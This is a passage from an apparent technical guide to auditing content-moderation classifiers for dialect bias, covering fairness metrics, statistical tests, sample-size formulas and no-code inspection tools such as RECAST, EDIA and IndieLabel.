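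Borkan and colleagues calculated these measures for the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier, using Dixon and colleagues' templates. In the first version, sentences containing "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. The classifier could tell toxic from harmless sentences containing the word, but more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic one without it. By the sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless text, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91. The BPSN AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84, but its negative AEG barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences with "gay" still scored higher than other harmless sentences in about 97% of pairs.

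They also tested both versions on real comments that people had labelled for toxicity and for the identities mentioned. They found more bias with these comments than with the templates. The sixth version was better on comments under 100 characters, which Jigsaw's extra training text had targeted, but the results for comments of all lengths changed much less.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

Equal error rates are not the only reasonable definition of fairness. A moderator might want a flag to mean the same thing in every variety, so that flagged posts are equally likely to be harmful. In the first table, 80 of variety A's 170 flags are correct (47%), but only 40 of variety B's 135 (30%), although the error rates are equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these figures:

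*false positive rate = h ÷ (1 − h) × (1 − c) ÷ c × (1 − miss rate)*

Here *h* is the share of a group's posts that are harmful, and *c* is the share of the group's flags that are correct. To make 47% of the flags in B correct while still catching 80% of B's harmful posts, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 45 of B's 950 harmless posts. The false positive rate would then be 4.7% for B and 10% for A.

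Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that its high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so ratings that were equally reliable for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

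A similar conflict affects scores. Scores are calibrated if they match the share of posts that are harmful in each group, so that, for example, 30% of each group's posts that score 0.3 are harmful. Two other fairness conditions are that the average score of harmless posts is the same in both groups, and that the average score of harmful posts is too. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that all three conditions can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of harmful posts. The conditions can hold approximately only if one of these exceptions approximately holds.

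*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups, with 50% of cases positive (in moderation, harmful) in the first and 30% in the second. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 makes both error rates roughly equal across the groups. But a post that scores 0.4 would then count as harmful in the second group and harmless in the first, even though it has a 40% chance of being harmful in either. A platform would also have to know which group each post belonged to.

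Equal flag rates also conflict with equal error rates. If the share of harmful posts differs between groups, a classifier can have both only if it flags harmful and harmless posts at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

In moderation, these results give a company only limited support for arguing that its gap is unavoidable, because the share of harmful posts in each variety comes from people's labels. If annotators mistake ordinary AAE for rudeness, AAE will seem to contain more harmful posts than it does, and the company will be using the annotators' bias to excuse the classifier's. The results also don't establish how large a gap has to be, and a better classifier could lower every error rate. Contrast pairs avoid the conflict because the auditor includes equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences in each variety. If the classifier still makes more errors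 in one variety, differences in how often people post harmful things can't be the reason.

### Allowing for chance

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20 of 200 harmless SAE posts and 40 of 200 harmless AAE posts. Another sample would give somewhat different numbers, so each rate needs a range. The Wilson interval gives one that remains reliable in small samples. For *x* errors in *n* cases, its two ends are:

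*(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x × (n − x) ÷ n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84)*

For 20 errors in 200, the part under the square root is 20 × 180 ÷ 200 + 0.96, or 18.96, and the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. For 40 errors in 200, it runs from 15.0% to 26.1%. The constants make these 95% intervals. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

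The formula in many textbooks, *p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*, is less suitable. If a classifier makes no errors in 20 cases, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that the classifier certainly never errs. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several methods on simulated data. Even with 100 cases, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer cases. They recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian alternative.

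The SAE and AAE intervals above do not overlap, which is good evidence of a real difference. But a difference can be real even when the intervals overlap. With 36 false flags instead of 40, the AAE interval would start at 13.3% and overlap with the SAE one, yet chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

It is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself. Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by Robert Newcombe that needs only the two Wilson intervals. To find the lower end, you measure how far the higher rate is from the bottom of its interval (20% − 15.0% = 5.0) and how far the lower rate is from the top of its interval (14.9% − 10% = 4.9). You then square both distances, add them, take the square root (7.0) and subtract it from the gap of 10 points. For the upper end, you do the same with the other two distances but add the result to the gap. The true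 gap is probably between 3 and 17 points.

Contrast pairs need a different calculation because the two sentences in a pair are not independent. The calculation uses only pairs whose two sentences get different verdicts. Suppose a classifier flags only the AAE sentence in 12 of 60 harmless pairs, only the SAE sentence in 2, and gives both sentences the same verdict in the other 46. If dialect made no difference, each of those 14 differing pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The formula `=2*BINOM.DIST(2,14,0.5,TRUE)` gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, which is 1.3%. Using pairs usually lets an auditor find a gap with fewer sentences.

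When groups are very small, an audit often can't show whether one is treated worse. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and compared its errors by language. The rebuilt classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language the software could not identify (16.7%) and 4 of 46 harmless clips in English (8.7%). The confidence interval for the 16.7% rate runs from 4.7% to 44.8%, and chance alone would produce a gap this large more than half the time. But a simulation suggested that the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting such a gap if it was real. The true gap would have to be roughly 36 to 41 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the result is not evidence that the classifier is fair.

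*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a test detected the same artificial gap in about 9% of runs with 5 cases and about 95% with 120. For groups too small to test, it recommends looking at how the system makes decisions. Subasi and Chudziak also did this. Their classifier read only the first 64 word fragments of a clip's speech and on-screen text, so it read a median of 57% of the text in Vietnamese clips and 76% in English ones. They did not test whether this cutoff changed any decisions, but it is a plausible cause of errors and easy to fix.

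### Comparing many varieties

Chance is a bigger problem when an audit ranks many varieties and reports the gap between the best and the worst. Some variety always comes last, even if the classifier treats them all alike. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published simulations of the average gap when the true error rate is 10% in every variety. The table gives their results in percentage points.

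| Varieties compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Even if a classifier treated ten varieties equally, an audit with 100 cases of each would typically show a gap of about 9 points. Quadrupling the cases to 400 of each would only halve that gap.

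Lum, Zhang and Bower showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) that the difference between the highest and lowest rate, their ratio and several other common summaries overstate inequality between groups, especially when some groups are small. They recommend using the variance, a standard measure of spread, because it is easy to correct for this. In a spreadsheet, VAR gives the variance of the groups' error rates. The auditor then calculates *rate × (1 − rate) ÷ cases* for each group. The average of these figures estimates how much of the variance comes from chance, and the auditor subtracts it from the variance. If ten groups with 100 cases each have error rates of around 10%, the amount to subtract is about 0.0009. An observed variance of 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 points) becomes 0.0016 (4 points). If the result is negative, the auditor sets it to zero.

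The bootstrap, which many analysts would use to put an interval around the gap, doesn't work when the gap is the highest rate minus the lowest. In a bootstrap, a program draws new samples from the auditor's own data, allowing repeats, calculates the gap in each one and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The gap can't be negative and is almost never exactly zero, so when there was no real gap in Sabadin and colleagues' simulations, the interval never included the true value. When the true gap was 10 points, only 64% to 76% of the 95% intervals included it. Lum and colleagues explain that resampling adds more chance variation to what is already in the data. They developed a "double-corrected" variance that removes both, and its intervals contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time.

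A permutation test avoids the problem by measuring how large a gap chance alone would produce. To test for over-flagging:

1. List only the harmless posts, with the variety in one column and the classifier's verdict in another.
2. Calculate each variety's false positive rate and the gap between the highest and the lowest.
3. Shuffle the verdicts and leave the varieties where they are. Each variety keeps the same number of posts, but any connection between variety and verdict is now accidental.
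4. Calculate the gap again and write it down.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Average the gaps from the shuffles to get the gap expected by chance. Then count the shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value, the approximate chance of seeing such a gap if variety made no difference.

To shuffle 400 verdicts in cells C2 to C401, an auditor can enter `=RAND()` in cells D2 to D401 and copy `=INDEX(C$2:C$401,RANK(D2,D$2:D$401))` down from E2 to E401. Each recalculation shuffles the list again, and Excel's data table feature can record the results of 1,000 recalculations. If a classifier wrongly flags 20 of 200 posts from one group and 40 of 200 from the other, about 8 shuffles in 1,000 would produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

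The first step matters because shuffling harmful and harmless posts together can produce false alarms. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated a classifier with the same miss rate in two groups, where 80% of one group's cases and 20% of the other's were positive. When they shuffled all the cases together, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time raised one 12% of the time. Dividing the gap by an estimate of its chance variation before comparing it with the shuffles brought this down to about 5%. For a single error rate, shuffling only the harmless posts or only the harmful ones is simpler.

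A classifier tends to get sentences from the same template right or wrong together, so the auditor should shuffle each template's sentences as a group, and do the same with posts by the same author. Sabadin and colleagues did this for the five systems they tested. The larger Qwen3Guard's miss rates for implicit hate differed by 68.6 points between its best and worst language, far more than the 23.5 expected by chance. Its false positive rates differed by 11.2 points, slightly less than the expected 11.6, so its ranking of languages by over-flagging means very little. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been for unrelated sentences. Writing new templates would have reduced that gap much more than adding sentences from the same templates.

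A low p-value shows that the classifier probably doesn't treat all the varieties equally, but the variety with the highest error rate may not be the one it serves worst. That error rate is also likely to be too high, because a variety is more likely to rank last when chance has raised its error rate in the sample. The auditor can check by testing that variety again on new posts.

### How many posts to test

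Sabadin and colleagues' simulations suggest that about 200 cases per variety give an 80% chance of detecting one variety with an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 per variety. These numbers are roughly the same for 5, 10 or 20 varieties.

For two groups, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, provide a formula. With groups of equal size and the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real gap), it becomes:

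*cases per group = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the error rates the auditor expects, perhaps from a small trial. For 10% and 20%, the answer is 196. For 10% and 15%, it is about 680, because halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

Only harmless posts count towards the false positive rate, and only harmful posts count towards the miss rate. If 5% of a variety's posts are harmful, an auditor would have to collect about 4,000 posts at random to get 200 harmful ones, which is a good reason to use written test sentences for under-flagging. Extra posts in one group can only partly make up for a shortage in the other. If the expected rates are 10% for SAE and 20% for AAE, even an unlimited supply of SAE posts would only reduce the number of AAE posts needed from 196 to about 125.

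An audit that compares both error rates, or several kinds of harm, needs these numbers for each comparison. A lay auditor who can collect only 400 posts will usually learn more by comparing two dialects than ten.

### Reporting both kinds of error

Suppose an audit tests 200 harmless and 200 harmful posts in each of three varieties and gets these results, with Wilson intervals in brackets:

| Variety | False positive rate | Miss rate |
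|---|---|---|
| SAE | 10% (6.6–14.9%) | 20% (15.0–26.1%) |
| AAE | 20% (15.0–26.1%) | 18% (13.3–23.9%) |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 3% (1.4–6.4%) | 95% (91.0–97.3%) |

The classifier barely distinguishes harmful from harmless posts in Hindi. It flags 5% of harmful posts and 3% of harmless ones, so flagging 4% of posts at random would work almost as well. People who write Hindi this way rarely lose a post, but they get almost no protection from abuse. The three guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested showed the same pattern in romanised Hindi. If a report gave only the false positive rates, Hindi would appear to be the best-treated variety.

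The miss rates alone would not show the problem for AAE speakers, who are about as well protected as SAE speakers but lose twice as many harmless posts. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both error rates for every variety, with the number of cases and the interval, and comparing the observed gap with the gap expected by chance. They also recommend stating the threshold and adding a measure that doesn't depend on it, such as AUC. In this example, AUC would help show whether a lower threshold for Hindi would catch more abuse or merely flag more posts at random.

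## Tools for inspecting the score of a single text

Measuring a classifier's error rate takes hundreds of posts, and it helps to have some idea of what to look for before collecting them. The quickest way to find out is to type a sentence into a program that displays a score, replace a word and see how the score changes. Several tools let people do this without writing code, but not all of them can be used to inspect a moderation classifier.

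### RECAST

*RECAST* (Wright, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) presents a web tool that works much like a spelling checker. A person types a comment, and a toxicity score from 0 to 100 changes as they edit. The tool underlines the words, using a darker line for those the classifier gave more weight. A fuller version, described in *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021), highlights in yellow the words for which it has a less toxic replacement. Hovering over a highlighted word brings up a list of replacements, and clicking on one swaps it in. Selecting part of the comment shows the score for that part alone.

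To find replacements, the program takes the 10 words used most similarly to the original word in general text, plus the 20 words most likely to fill the gap according to a language model. It drops any that score above 0.4 on their own (on a scale from 0 to 1) and any that don't lower the score of the whole comment. The user has to check whether the new sentence means the same thing, because the program doesn't.

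The tool's classifier is BERT, an older language model, which the team trained further on about 313,000 Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw published. They chose it as a stand-in for the systems platforms use, so its scores don't show what any particular platform would do. But it reproduces a familiar error, giving "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 92, close to the 95% that Sap and colleagues got from Perspective.

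In the main user study, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor and then four others with RECAST. 78% found RECAST easy to use, and 80% said it helped them understand what makes the classifier label a comment toxic. Several noticed that the classifier reacted to individual words, and some that it penalised slang. One participant in effect carried out a small audit, finding that the classifier over-flagged an affectionate sentence beginning "I love this motherfucker", which scored 100%, and under-flagged "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow", which scored 2%. But the study relied on what people said they had learned and didn't test whether they could predict the scores of new comments.

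Wright and colleagues then had 1,458 other people judge the edited comments. The classifier labelled 9.9% of the comments edited without RECAST as toxic, but only 2.4% of those edited with it. But the human raters judged the RECAST edits toxic more often than the others. People had learned to avoid the classifier's toxic label without making their comments kinder. Everyone edited without RECAST first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of either difference.

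### How programs highlight words

RECAST's underlines show attention weights. When BERT processes a sentence, it repeatedly updates the numbers that represent each word by mixing in information from the other words, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. The classifier bases its score on an extra position that collects information from the whole sentence. For each word, RECAST averages the weights from this position to the word in the last round of mixing. A large weight means that a lot of information came from that word's position. It doesn't show whether the information raised or lowered the score, and by the last round each position also contains information from other words.

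Gradient methods instead calculate how much the score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. One version, integrated gradients, adds up these effects as the input changes in small steps from a blank input to the real text. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give.

Anyone with a text box can use a simpler method, which is to delete a word and check the score again. But deleting one word at a time can hide a cause. Suppose a comment contains "moron" and "idiotic" and gets these invented scores:

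| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| "Moron" only | 0.92 |
| "Idiotic" only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Deleting only "moron" lowers the score by 0.05, and deleting only "idiotic" lowers it by 0.03, but deleting both lowers it by 0.85. Deleting one word at a time therefore understates how much each word matters. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. "Moron" adds 0.82 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, an average of 0.435. "Idiotic" averages 0.415, and the two values add up to 0.85. Longer texts have so many combinations of words that programs have to estimate the values from a sample.

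Wright and colleagues chose attention because it took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for integrated gradients. On 50 comments, both methods agreed well with words the researchers had marked by hand (0.87 and 0.86, where 1 is the maximum). This is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure divides the number of shared words by the size of the smaller set, so a program that marks only one of the five words a person marked still gets a 1. The team had also tuned the cut-offs to match human markings.

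A more basic problem is that checking highlights against human judgement tests whether they are plausible, but an auditor needs them to be faithful. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) defines highlights as plausible if a person would have chosen similar words and faithful if they capture what the model based its decision on, and it asks raters to score each quality from 1 to 5. If a classifier penalises "finna" for no good reason, a faithful highlight will look implausible.

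The method that best matches human markings may not be the most faithful. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tested faithfulness by removing the highlighted words and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. Attention came closest to human markings on one hate speech collection, but the faithfulness of gradient methods held up better across languages. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found no clear link between how faithful a method was and how well its highlights of identity words revealed racial bias, so faithfulness alone is not enough to identify a good method for finding bias.

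Readers can also misjudge accurate highlights. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that word length, sentence length and the number of examples people had already seen affected how important they thought a word was. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the highlighting of neighbouring words also affected these judgements.

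In one RECAST example, replacing "idiotic" with "nonsensical" lowered a comment's score, but "moron" was then underlined more faintly than "video". Someone who took the underlines as reasons for the score would conclude that "video" contributed more than "moron". Highlights are still useful for choosing what to test. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Shapley values for harmless comments that a classifier had flagged sometimes pointed to a single swear word or political term. An auditor can replace that word, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the flag disappears.

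### The Dialectal Bias Analyser

Ghimire built the Dialectal Bias Analyser to teach the public about this kind of bias. The screen has a text box and two buttons. "Suggest Example" fills the box with a sentence from a list of pairs, such as "I am not bothering anyone" and "I ain't bothering nobody". "Analyse Text" runs toxic-bert and displays scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. A slider below the scores sets the threshold for the verdict, "TOXIC" or "NOT TOXIC", without changing the scores.

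One pair of sentences describes a man pointing a gun at a woman. The toxicity score is 0.68 if the man is "Christian" and 0.90 if he is "Muslim". With the slider at 0.70, the tool labels only the "Muslim" sentence toxic. At 0.60 it would label both toxic, and at 0.95 neither.

To check that the examples reflected a wider pattern, Ghimire ran toxic-bert on the 10,000 AAE and 10,000 SAE tweets described earlier. The table shows the average scores, with ratios calculated before rounding.

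| Score | AAE | SAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.031 | 0.008 | 3.6 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 |

The largest ratio is for identity hate, but both groups' averages are so low that few of these tweets can have scored above 0.5. Half of the AAE tweets scored about 0.05 or less for toxicity, so a minority with high scores must have raised the average. The obscenity scores suggest that many of those high-scoring tweets contained swear words.

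Ghimire also reports that AAE tweets had a higher false positive rate at every threshold except the extremes. These rates have the weaknesses described earlier: the two samples may differ in topic, a model assigned the dialect labels, and Ghimire counted every tweet as harmless. The typed pairs avoid some of these problems, but there are only a few pairs.

Ghimire reports no user study, so it is unknown whether the slider teaches people what it is meant to teach. The model is old, and its developers now recommend a successor that Ghimire had not tested. RECAST's classifier is also a version of BERT trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, so matching results from the two tools are not independent evidence.

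### EDIA

EDIA (a Spanish acronym for "Stereotypes and Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence") comes from Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina. *Bias assessment for experts in discrimination, not in computer science* (Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tool for people who know about discrimination but not programming or statistics. It inspects word embeddings and masked language models, two components that developers use to build language software, and does not give a toxicity score. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. A masked language model predicts missing words in a sentence.

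To study an embedding, the user describes two extremes with lists of words, such as "woman, girl, she" and "man, boy, he", and adds words of interest, such as professions. The program compares lists of numbers using cosine similarity:

*similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))*

The result is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A bar shows which extreme each profession is closer to. Another tab shows how often a word occurs in the training text and gives example sentences.

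For a masked language model, the user types a sentence with an asterisk in place of the missing word and supplies words to fill the gap. In "The * stayed at home to look after the children", for instance, the user could compare "mother" and "father". The tool shows how strongly the model prefers each version, and the user can save the sentences to test other models.

Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues (2022), in *A methodology to characterize bias and harmful stereotypes in natural language processing*, illustrate the process with an invented case based on their workshops. A public office's software keeps sending Latin American immigrants' applications for business grants to the immigration department. A data scientist looks at the embedding and finds "hairdresser" and "bakery" closer to "Latin American" than to "North American", but other results make little sense to her. A social worker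 then replaces these single terms with longer lists. He drops "shop", which often means Photoshop, and "capoeira trainer", which is rare and gives unexpected results. The results then match the errors he set out to explain.

His knowledge improves the lists, but he stops revising them when the results fit his suspicion, and stopping at a different point might have given a different answer. The results also depend heavily on the choice of words. When the researchers translated a list of 16 English words into Spanish, the number closer to the feminine extreme fell from 8 to 5, partly because the Spanish word they used for "nurse", "enfermero", is grammatically masculine.

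The team held four workshops, two before building the graphical interface and two after. It reports attendance inconsistently, mentioning 70 and 30 experts in one passage and three workshops of 50 people in another. Participants explored prejudice against older, fat, disabled and poor people, among others. In one workshop, they found that a Spanish language model associated words for female sexuality with disease and words for male sexuality with health.

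In earlier sessions with a simpler tool, junior data scientists applied the method without much criticism, while social scientists wanted to see the sentences behind the numbers. One said, "I feel like I am torturing the data". The team added the example sentences in response. Participants were satisfied with EDIA, but that doesn't establish that the biases they found were real or affected any application. Most of the experts worked on gender, and the team evaluated the tool only in Spanish.

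EDIA can't show whether a moderation classifier over-flags anyone. A classifier built on a biased component may not reproduce its bias, and labels can introduce bias the component lacked. Alonso Alemany and colleagues cite evidence that reducing the measured bias of a component does not reliably reduce bias in applications. An auditor can still reuse the material people write. According to A+ Alliance's *E.D.I.A*, the team has since begun collecting community-built datasets of stereotypes in Argentina and preparing teaching materials for other languages. Sentences from these datasets could serve as test cases for a classifier.

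### The Language Interpretability Tool and BiasTestGPT

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIT, a tool from Google researchers that combines a text editor with a table of examples. A user can edit a text, compare two versions side by side, highlight words by several methods and then search up to about 10,000 other texts for the same pattern. In one demonstration, the researchers tested whether a classifier of film reviews handled "not" correctly. It was right about all 56 reviews containing the word. They then removed "not" from one of these, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", and the classification changed from negative to strongly positive. Checking all 56 reviews gave them much better evidence than the edited sentence alone.

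LIT can inspect a moderation classifier, but someone has to write a short Python program to load the model and the texts. PAIR-code's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the current instructions under the tool's new name, offers ready-made online demos that need no installation. Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) lists developers and researchers as the intended audience. A lay auditor could use LIT with a programmer's help, though many of its screens assume technical knowledge.

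BiasTestGPT requires no programming. In the version that Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues describe in *BiasTestGPT* (2023), a user enters words for two social groups and two sets of attributes, and ChatGPT writes sentences that combine them. The tool then reports how often a chosen language model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version of a sentence than to the alternative. Testing a built-in bias uses stored sentences, but generating new ones requires a key for OpenAI's paid service. Like EDIA, BiasTestGPT tests language models, not moderation classifiers.

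Eight people with little or no technical knowledge of language models tried the tool. They gave it an average usability score of 74.7 out of 100, not significantly different from the usual average of 68. Some were unsure whether a fair model would score 0% or 50%. It would score 50%, because it would choose each version half of the time. Users also need to read the generated sentences. Of about 1,500 that the researchers inspected, 6.9% used a word in the wrong sense, such as "drama" for something other than theatre, and 5% did not connect the group with the attribute.

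### From a hunch to a recorded result

Suppose an auditor suspects that a classifier penalises "ain't". The auditor writes this down, opens the Dialectal Bias Analyser and tries its pair of sentences about not bothering anyone. The AAE version scores higher, but it differs from the SAE version in two ways, so the auditor also tries each change separately. The toxicity scores here are invented.

| | "…bothering anyone" | "…bothering nobody" |
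|---|---|---|
| **"I am not…"** | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| **"I ain't…"** | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Both changes raise the score, and "ain't" raises it more. The full AAE sentence scores seven times as high as the SAE one, but a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of the four sentences.

The bigger problem is that the auditor chose this one example expecting it to work, so it can't show how often the classifier makes such errors. A classifier could favour neither dialect overall but still score the AAE version at least 0.2 higher in 5% of pairs and at least 0.2 lower in another 5%. Someone who tried 20 unrelated pairs on it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one gap that large against AAE. If they saved only that pair, the classifier would look biased against AAE.

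People also tend to try the words they already suspect and stop when the result agrees with them. One participant in the BiasTestGPT study said, "Yeah, that kind of confirms my intuition". Alonso Alemany and colleagues warn that users may also make the opposite mistake of treating a tool like theirs as proof that a model is unbiased.

The auditor therefore writes 20 new contrast pairs before running any of them. The two texts in each pair differ only in "ain't", and some pairs cover topics that the auditor expects the classifier to handle well. Another speaker of the dialect checks the wording. The auditor then runs every pair and saves the date, the model's name and version, the exact texts, all six scores and the threshold, along with the earlier attempts.

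Suppose the "ain't" version scores higher for toxicity in 16 pairs and lower in 4. If the word made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time. In one pair, only the "ain't" version crosses the 0.5 threshold. The auditor can record that toxic-bert tends to score these sentences higher with "ain't", and that the word changed the classification in 1 pair out of 20. To find out how often the word gets harmless posts removed, the auditor needs real posts, and perhaps a tool such as IndieLabel that can handle thousands.

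## Tools for auditing thousands of posts without programming

Someone who reads 100 posts an hour would need a 40-hour week to label 4,000. Several tools shorten this work by extending a small amount of human judgement to many more texts. The software can predict how a person would rate posts, write test sentences for the person to check, or sort complaints from many users into patterns. The auditor has to keep track of which judgements a person made and which the software predicted, because a wrong prediction can look like an error by the classifier.

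### IndieLabel

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a web tool that lets people with no technical background audit Perspective. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps. The user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones near the threshold, where a small difference of opinion changes whether a comment counts as toxic. The tool then takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts how the user would rate thousands of other comments.

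Next, the user picks a topic from a menu or creates one from a list of words. For comments on that topic, a bar chart shows where Perspective's score agrees or disagrees with the user's predicted rating. The user opens some of these comments, selects the ones that best show a problem and adds notes explaining why they are or aren't toxic. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour and produces a report for the developers.

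IndieLabel compares the classifier with one person because people differ about toxicity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that toxicity ratings varied with raters' experience of harassment, their attitudes towards filtering and whether they belonged to a group that harassers often target. An average over all annotators can hide the views of a small community. But an IndieLabel report shows only where Perspective's ratings differ from those of the report's author, and other members of the author's community may rate the same posts differently.

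### How 20 ratings become thousands

The prediction uses collaborative filtering, a method that shops and streaming services use to recommend products and films. It needs each annotator's individual ratings, because a majority label doesn't show which annotators agreed with each other. Lam and colleagues took the ratings from the classifier's training data.

A simplified version with invented ratings shows the idea. Here 0 means "not at all toxic" and 4 means "extremely toxic".

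| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | New comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User** | 0 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| **Annotator A** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Annotator B** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Annotator C** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

On the first three comments, A's ratings match the user's exactly, B's differ by 1 on average and C's by 3. The program can give each annotator a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + average difference), which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. The predicted rating is then the weighted average:

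*(1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.9*

The ordinary average of the three ratings would be 1.7. In a real collection, each annotator rates only some of the comments, so a trained model estimates such patterns from everyone's ratings at once.

The method works best for users who resemble some of the annotators. If all three annotators misread a friendly AAE comment and rated it 3 or 4, no weighting of their ratings could produce the 0 an AAE speaker would give it. Perspective learned from the same kind of ratings, so it would probably score the comment as toxic too. The tool would then wrongly show that the user agrees with Perspective.

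Stanford HAI reports that the team showed 20 ratings to be enough to train the model, but gives no figure for the size of the error. A user can measure the error for their own case by rating another 20 comments, chosen at random, before seeing the predictions. The usual summary is the mean absolute error:

*mean absolute error = sum of the differences between predicted and actual ratings, ignoring signs ÷ number of comments*

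If the actual ratings are 0, 1, 2 and 4 and the predictions are 0.6, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.6, the average error is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4) ÷ 4, or 0.5. Even an error this small can change a comment's label. If the user counts a comment as toxic from 2 upwards, the third prediction labels a toxic comment harmless, while the other three errors change nothing. It therefore helps to also count how many predictions fall on the wrong side of the threshold, especially within the dialect or topic under audit. With only 20 comments that count is rough, but it would reveal a model that gets half of them wrong.

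### When the prediction is wrong

Suppose a topic contains 100 comments. Perspective's classification matches the user's real opinion on 90 of them, the predicted rating matches it on 80, and their errors are independent. The comments then divide as follows.

| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier is right** | 72 (they agree) | 18 (they disagree) |
| **Classifier is wrong** | 8 (they disagree) | 2 (they agree) |

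The tool highlights 26 disagreements, but the classifier is wrong in only 8. In the other 18, the user would agree with the classifier after reading the comment. For example, a comment might use an innocent-looking nickname that people in the user's town know as an insult. The classifier correctly flags it, but the predicted rating is low because the annotators had never heard the nickname, so the chart makes this look like over-flagging. A user who reported 26% as the classifier's error rate would overstate it by a factor of 2.6.

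Reading the 26 highlighted comments is enough to remove the 18 false alarms, but it doesn't reveal the 2 errors that the classifier and the prediction share. There may be many more shared errors if both learned from the same annotators. In the worst case, the prediction is wrong on all 10 comments that the classifier gets wrong and on 10 others. The tool then highlights only those 10 others, which the classifier judged correctly, and misses every real error.

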